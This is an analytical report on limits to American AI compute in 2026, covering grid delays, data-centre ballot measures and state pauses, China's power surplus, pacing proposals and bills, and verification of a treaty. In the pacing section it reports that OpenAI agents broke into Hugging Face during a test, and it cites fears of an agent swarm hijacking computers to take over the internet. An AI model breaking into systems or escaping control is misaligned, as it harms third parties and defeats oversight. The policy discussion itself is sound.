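Builders can finish a large US data centre in under two years, but the wait for a grid connection can exceed five, according to Wood Mackenzie research in pv magazine's *U.S. data center pipeline growth slows as grid constraints mount* (2026). By the end of 2025, large customers, most of them data centres, had signed construction or supply agreements for 183 gigawatts, or 22% of US peak demand. T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* reports that in PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia and Pennsylvania, such agreements there total three times the generating capacity that Wood Mackenzie expects from projects in the queue.

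Many developers therefore plan to generate their own electricity, usually with gas. A data centre with its own plant can open before the utility is ready to connect it. Batteries can also shorten the wait, because a site that covers its own peaks puts less strain on the grid. In a Bloom Energy survey reported by Energy Central (2026), nearly a third of developers planned campuses powered entirely on site by 2030, though Bloom sells on-site power equipment.

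Gas turbines are now scarce too. Orders doubled between 2024 and 2025 and prices rose by 50%, according to MasterResource, a blog that favours free energy markets. The three largest manufacturers, GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi, can take up to five years to deliver one. Many grid connections take as long, so on-site gas mostly helps developers who have already ordered turbines or can find used ones. A gas plant also needs an air-quality permit, usually from a state agency.

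### Federal permitting orders

President Biden issued an order in his last week in office to open federal land to large AI data centres. President Trump replaced it in July 2025 with one directing agencies to speed up environmental reviews and offer federal sites for projects needing more than 100 megawatts. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) describes Trump's fast track as building on Biden's.

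There is little evidence that either order has shortened projects. Most large data centres stand on private land, and their slowest steps are usually grid connections, local zoning and state permits, which federal agencies mostly don't control. The federal government has a larger role at a planned campus in Ohio, which SoftBank and SB Energy are developing with the Energy Department. OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts there. Construction of the first phase should start this year, and capacity should open in stages from 2028, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*. The largest private sites have been about as quick, although none is close to that size.

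In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting developers start building gas plants and data centres before they have air permits, according to Development Docket's *Full Archive*. In June two senators, one from each party, were negotiating a law to simplify federal permitting, but they said the administration's hostility to renewable energy had complicated the talks, according to Canary Media.

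### The November ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them by CNBC's count. It won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Other tallies differ slightly because they include different measures or used early returns. Nieboer counts 44 losses in 45 votes and puts median support for limits at about 77%, both in counties that Trump won and in those that Kamala Harris won.

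Ohio had 21 of the measures, and eleven of those were bans, which passed with about 73% of the vote on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Other towns required a public vote on new projects or paused approvals for about six months. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure puts a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In Piqua, Ohio, voters passed a charter amendment aimed at a 1.4-gigawatt Meta campus and recalled the mayor.

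*Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the most common approach, especially in the Midwest, was to limit electrical demand, typically to 25 megawatts. This is closer to a domestic GPU cap than any federal rule. A 25-megawatt site can hold about 5,800 to 10,000 Rubins, so a company couldn't build a 100,000-chip cluster in a town with this limit. But those chips would have the computing power of 50,000 to 90,000 H100s, about as much as Huawei's Horinger site has now. The limit applies to each site, and the company can still build elsewhere.

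The votes directly affect little capacity. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counts at least 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts of affected capacity among projects that have reported their size, most of it in Piqua. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and in Ohio those with permits or under construction look likely to proceed, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

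### State pauses and a national moratorium

Governors can affect much more capacity than towns can. In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, halting permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). New York had 205 megawatts of large data centres operating, compared with more than 7,000 in Texas. Republican governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections in Texas in August pending an audit, according to McGuireWoods (2026). The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September but resumed on November 17. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from January 19 until the legislature passes protections for residents.

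Nine states, with 158.6 gigawatts of planned data centre capacity (41% of the national total), now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on construction. All of OpenAI's planned capacity is in states whose new governors backed a pause. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that lawmakers in New Mexico, where OpenAI is building a campus with Oracle, are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months.

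The pauses would probably delay far less than 41% of planned capacity. Rystad estimates that a Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts. If the pauses lasted another year, national capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177. Cleanview counts all planned capacity in the nine states, including projects that may never go ahead, while Rystad counts only the capacity it expects to open and estimates the delay. About half of what developers plan for 2027–28 is already under construction or has a roof. Rystad's estimates may still be too optimistic if local officials who have seen colleagues lose their jobs start refusing projects that no law forbids.

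Stricter terms from utilities could outlast the pauses. For contracts signed from January, Virginia will require customers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs could need $375 million to $650 million in collateral. Meta could raise that easily, but a developer with no customer yet might not be able to. The rule would discourage speculative projects, many of which would never have housed GPUs anyway.

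Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced bills for a national moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Trump supports data centres and called Abbott's pause "a mistake", so he would probably veto such a bill. State pauses push some projects to other states, which causes delays but does not necessarily reduce the number of chips in the country. If companies build abroad, the United States loses the data centre but an American company still controls the compute. Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia in the week of the elections.

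### China's spare electricity

In 2024 China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States added 51, according to Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China. Most of China's addition was wind and solar, which generate far less over a year than they would at full capacity, but China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. After touring China's AI hubs in 2025, Ma wrote that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

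The Chinese government also directs data centres to inland regions with surplus wind and solar power, such as Inner Mongolia, under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S* reports that Chinese data centres can pay less than half the American price for electricity and go from planning to operation in months. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding computing hardware.

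But the hardware costs more than twice as much as the building. By Epoch AI's ratios, the servers and networking for a 400-megawatt site cost about $10 billion if all the power goes to computing equipment, so China's saving on construction equals about 15% of the hardware cost. Using Huawei's chips, as at Horinger, adds more to the cost of computing than China saves on construction.

China has far more electricity than its chips can use. At Horinger's efficiency, all the AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026 would need about 1.9 gigawatts for computing equipment, less than half a per cent of the generating capacity that China added in 2024. More power stations would therefore do little for Chinese AI until China gets more or better chips. Chinese technology companies have also spent about $67 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022, compared with more than $865 billion for American ones,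 according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*.

### When power could matter more than chips

In the United States chips and power are both scarce, and the balance could shift within a few years. Nvidia should ship 5.9 million chips in 2026. If the United States gets 78% of them, the same as its share of new compute in the first half of the year, they will need roughly 12 to 20 gigawatts at Rubin's power use per chip. Rystad's forecast for 2027–28 implies about 36 gigawatts of new capacity a year, which would be enough.

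The same share of the nearly 100 million H100e projected for Nvidia in 2028 would need 22 to 38 gigawatts if all the chips were Rubins, and Google's and Amazon's own chips would need more. Rystad expects only about 25 gigawatts a year in 2029–30. Later chips will probably do more work per watt, and developers may announce projects that aren't in the forecast yet. Still, electricity could plausibly become the tighter limit on American compute around 2028 or soon after.

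Power constraints would take much longer to cancel the American advantage. Even if the United States could add only 25 gigawatts a year and used it all for Rubins at Supermicro's more cautious rate, it would gain about 50 million H100e annually. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. China could use its spare electricity much sooner if it could import large numbers of American chips, so a power shortage in the United States would make export controls more important. It would also make them harder to keep, because Nvidia would have chips that its American customers couldn't power and a foreign market with the electricity to run them.

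## The 2026 proposals to slow American AI development

In the second half of 2026, people inside the industry began asking the government to slow American AI on purpose, whereas slow grid connections and local votes hold it up as a side effect. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to back an international effort to pace automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress on September 12. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

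*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for a slowdown. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but argues that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

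### Waits and capability limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally, and selling it. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's. A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Officials could also block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

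The wait restricts what a lab does with a model and leaves its chips alone. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Staff can carry on research with older models in the meantime, so a wait costs less time than it lasts. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w months delays the lab by:

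delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

A three-month wait to use a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast sets research back by one month. If the model makes research three times as fast, the wait sets it back by two months. The rule therefore causes only a short delay while AI is a modest help to researchers, but a delay of nearly three months once AI does most of the research.

Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A lab that waits alone could fall behind its American rivals well before a Chinese lab caught up, which is a good reason to want a law that binds all American labs.

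OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggest perplexity as the measure, which is e raised to the power of a model's loss and is lower when the model predicts text better. DeepMind's 2022 scaling formula gives a perplexity of about 6.4 for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about 6.1 for one of 10^26 FLOP.

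Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs to use more reinforcement learning. A limit on how well the underlying model predicts text wouldn't have caught DeepSeek's R1, because most of R1's advantage over V3 came from reinforcement learning.

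Critics of Amodei's plan disagree about whether it is too weak or too strong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of it but doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He also reports that labs promised evaluators full access but have not given it, partly to protect trade secrets. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how to keep the regulator honest, and that only the established labs can afford the lawyers such rules require.

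### The bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main bills would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would stop a company from buying chips.

The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised the bill so that states could keep stricter rules. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally signed on to the new version, which contains no binding federal safety standards.

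Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act is the only proposal that could directly limit computing power. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, according to Jacobs's office, and then a discussion draft. The draft would let the Commerce Department's CAISI hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", and computing power is the most obvious input. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which would amount to a ban on fully automating it. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

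The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach because it excludes incidents during structured testing.

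The most restrictive proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency writes safety rules. WLRN quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A regulator could take that to mean beating people at everything or only at most things, and AI could reach those two thresholds years apart. Casar responded to Amodei's plan by writing that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

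| Proposal | What it would restrict | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Training, release, and use of new models in research | Indirect, if officials block a training run |
| OpenAI's limits | How capable a model may be | Indirect |
| FRONTIER Act | Development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Indirect, through a suspension |
| MONITOR Act | Release of a model before approval | None |
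| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release, growth in capability and automated research | Direct, if CAISI limits inputs |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Running a system after an incident | Indirect, through a shutdown order |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced development | Frontier training would stop |

A compute threshold can also decide which companies a bill covers without limiting their compute. In October David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that covered models above 10^25 FLOP, arguing that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million is higher, at about 6×10^25 FLOP based on the cost per operation DeepSeek reported for V3. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft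 was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has called warnings of an AI catastrophe a hoax. He prefers the accord that he and the leading companies signed in September, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. The accord relies largely on internal and external safety audits, and the White House has given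 frontier developers until December 31 to hire the outside auditors.

### Would limits at home hand China the lead?

Sacks has argued against limits on the grounds that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". His argument holds only if China would keep its pace while America slowed, the lead is too short to give up any of it, and losing the lead would do more harm than the dangers the limits are meant to reduce.

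Republican Representative Brett Guthrie doubts that China would hold back because America did, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions, but Chinese labs' speed depends partly on what American labs publish and sell. Chinese labs distill American models, use methods that American labs have already shown to work, buy similar training material more cheaply, and may steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American labs stop advancing, Chinese labs have less to follow. Casar defends an American slowdown on these grounds, as do Lifland and colleagues.

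China also depends on America for hardware. 80,000 Hours points out that Tencent has rented top chips from the American company Oracle, and that ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Washington can reduce this supply. After it threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export them, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

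So the length of the lead depends partly on policy, and the effect of chip exports, like that of a wait, can be measured in months of lead lost. By the formula that converts a compute ratio into a lag, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, doubling China's compute would shorten the US lead by about three months. The 880,000 or so chips that BIS approved for China by May would have shortened it by about 1.3 months if they had all arrived. These figures are rough, but someone who thinks every month counts has as much reason to oppose large chip sales as to oppose a wait, yet Sacks pushed to loosen the controls.

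Amodei wants stricter controls because they would give American labs time to be careful. He asks Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres outside China. Anthropic has argued this way for some time. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but Amodei's proposal would also subject Anthropic to waits and inspections.

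Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how a small lead in models would turn into military dominance. He asks why models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep all of those aside. One concrete answer from supporters of racing is that a lead gives defenders time. A column in the Hindustan Times, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, calls it crucial that America's cyber defenders get the newest tools before hackers do. A lead of a few months helps with that even if it never produces dominance.

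In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri goes further and argues that a country that drops safety rules to win the AI race makes itself less safe. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters have to believe that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that speed brings more security than oversight does. He rejects all three claims. To show that leads vanish, he cites the gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, but such percentages are a poor measure of how many months one country is ahead. His argument about security is stronger, because unsafe models can help terrorists make biological weapons, spread disinformation or escape their developers' control, whichever country built them.

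Abiri's view differs from the usual account of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that slows down alone loses, and only a binding agreement helps. If Abiri is right, the United States would gain from safety rules even if China adopted none. Which view fits depends on where the harm falls. The Hugging Face breach supports Abiri's view, since an American lab's own agents did the damage, but a Chinese model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards would threaten American networks however careful American labs were.

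### Spending a lead of six and a half months

Suppose American labs are 6.5 months ahead, and a rule stops all their progress for three months. If China's pace doesn't change, it gains three months and the lead falls to 3.5. If half of China's pace depends on American progress, it gains only 1.5 months and the lead falls to 5. In general, after n waits of w months each:

lead = 6.5 − n × w × (1 − d)

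Here d is the share of China's pace that depends on American progress. For three-month waits:

| Number of waits | Lead if d = 0 (months) | Lead if d = 0.25 (months) | Lead if d = 0.5 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −0.25 | 2 |
| 4 | −5.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

A negative number means that China is ahead. The United States could wait twice without falling behind if China's pace didn't depend on America's at all (d = 0), and four times if half of it did. With a lead of 12 months, the top of Amodei's range, it could wait four times even if d were zero. But the table assumes that American development stops completely during each wait. Under Amodei's rule, with a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, each three-month wait would shorten the lead by only one month, and six waits would still leave half a month if d were zero.

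A limit on compute would shrink the American lead gradually. If a law froze American labs' training compute while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 13-fold, and progress would slow to ln(3) / ln(13), or 43% of its former speed. China would erase a 6.5-month lead in about 11 months if its own pace didn't change, and in about 23 months if half of that pace depended on American progress. The lead would probably disappear sooner, because labs need compute to test new algorithms.

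A one-time cut in compute would shorten the American lead less than a freeze would. Halving American labs' compute would shorten it by about three months, as would doubling China's. If Chinese copying closes half of any gap, the loss would be half as large.

The model leaves out several important factors. It holds d constant, but d should shrink as the lead does, because a closer follower has less left to copy. China would then slow down for a different reason, since it would have to make the discoveries itself with far fewer chips. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier far on its own, which is partly why he considers the American advantage larger than Amodei does.

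It also leaves out the time between waits. If Anthropic's and Moonshot's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at their July rates, nine months of normal work would add at least two months to the lead. That would nearly make up for one three-month wait a year, even with d at zero. Nobody knows whether those rates will last.

The arithmetic's biggest omission is AI that speeds up AI research. With such AI, a month's lead could represent far more progress than it does today, and a three-month wait could give up progress that now takes a year. Advocates of racing can fairly say that this is the worst time to stop, because whoever automates research first might pull away for good. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise, since self-improvement at that speed "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The arithmetic doesn't settle the disagreement,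 because it measures the lead but leaves out the value of the safety work done during a wait and of the accidents it might prevent.

If rules instead delayed the release of finished models, for example by six months for testing, American labs could continue their research, and Chinese labs would have no new answers to train on. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the true gap between American and Chinese labs and perhaps widen it, although the gap between their released models would seem to shrink. American labs would lose revenue during the delay, but ChinaTalk doubts that much of it would go to Chinese companies.

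### Checking an agreement with China

If China agreed to the same limits, the United States could slow AI development without losing its lead. Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty", and Amodei wants coordination with Beijing alongside strict export controls. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but there is little public sign that China wants to manage AI jointly.

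Even if China were willing to negotiate, the terms would be difficult. An equal cap on training compute would affect the two countries very differently. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with about 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of what xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4. A cap at Grok 4's level would stop American labs from going further but let DeepSeek increase its training compute fiftyfold. A cap low enough to slow both would rule out training runs that American labs already do. China might also ask for looser export controls in return, which would remove the margin Amodei relies on.

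To check compliance with a compute limit, inspectors would need a record of every advanced chip, including its maker, owner and location, updated whenever a chip was sold, moved or scrapped. They would also need to visit sites or use location checks like those in the Chip Security Act. Huawei would have to declare its chip production, and someone would have to compare the declarations with the wafers and memory Huawei used.

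The starting stock of chips is the hardest part to verify. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100e. A tenth of that could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about four and a half months, if the chips reached a third of their rated speed. Inspectors could miss a cluster that size in the records, but it would draw roughly 110 to 270 megawatts, depending on whether its efficiency was closer to that of Colossus 2 or Horinger. Its cooling equipment would be visible in satellite images, as Horinger's was, so a single site would be hard to conceal. A government could spread the chips over many smaller sites, though training would be slower.

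Inspectors can't tell from a chip's location whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. They would need records of the workloads, or people inside the data centres. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. American labs already hesitate to show evaluators everything, and Chinese labs would have more reason to refuse foreigners, who might take secrets or military information home.

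A ban on using new models for research would be even harder to check. A lab can copy a finished model to another building, and the chips running it look the same from outside whether the lab is using it to write advertisements or to design the next model. An international agreement would therefore probably have to start with chips and large training runs, even though the leading American proposals mostly regulate models.
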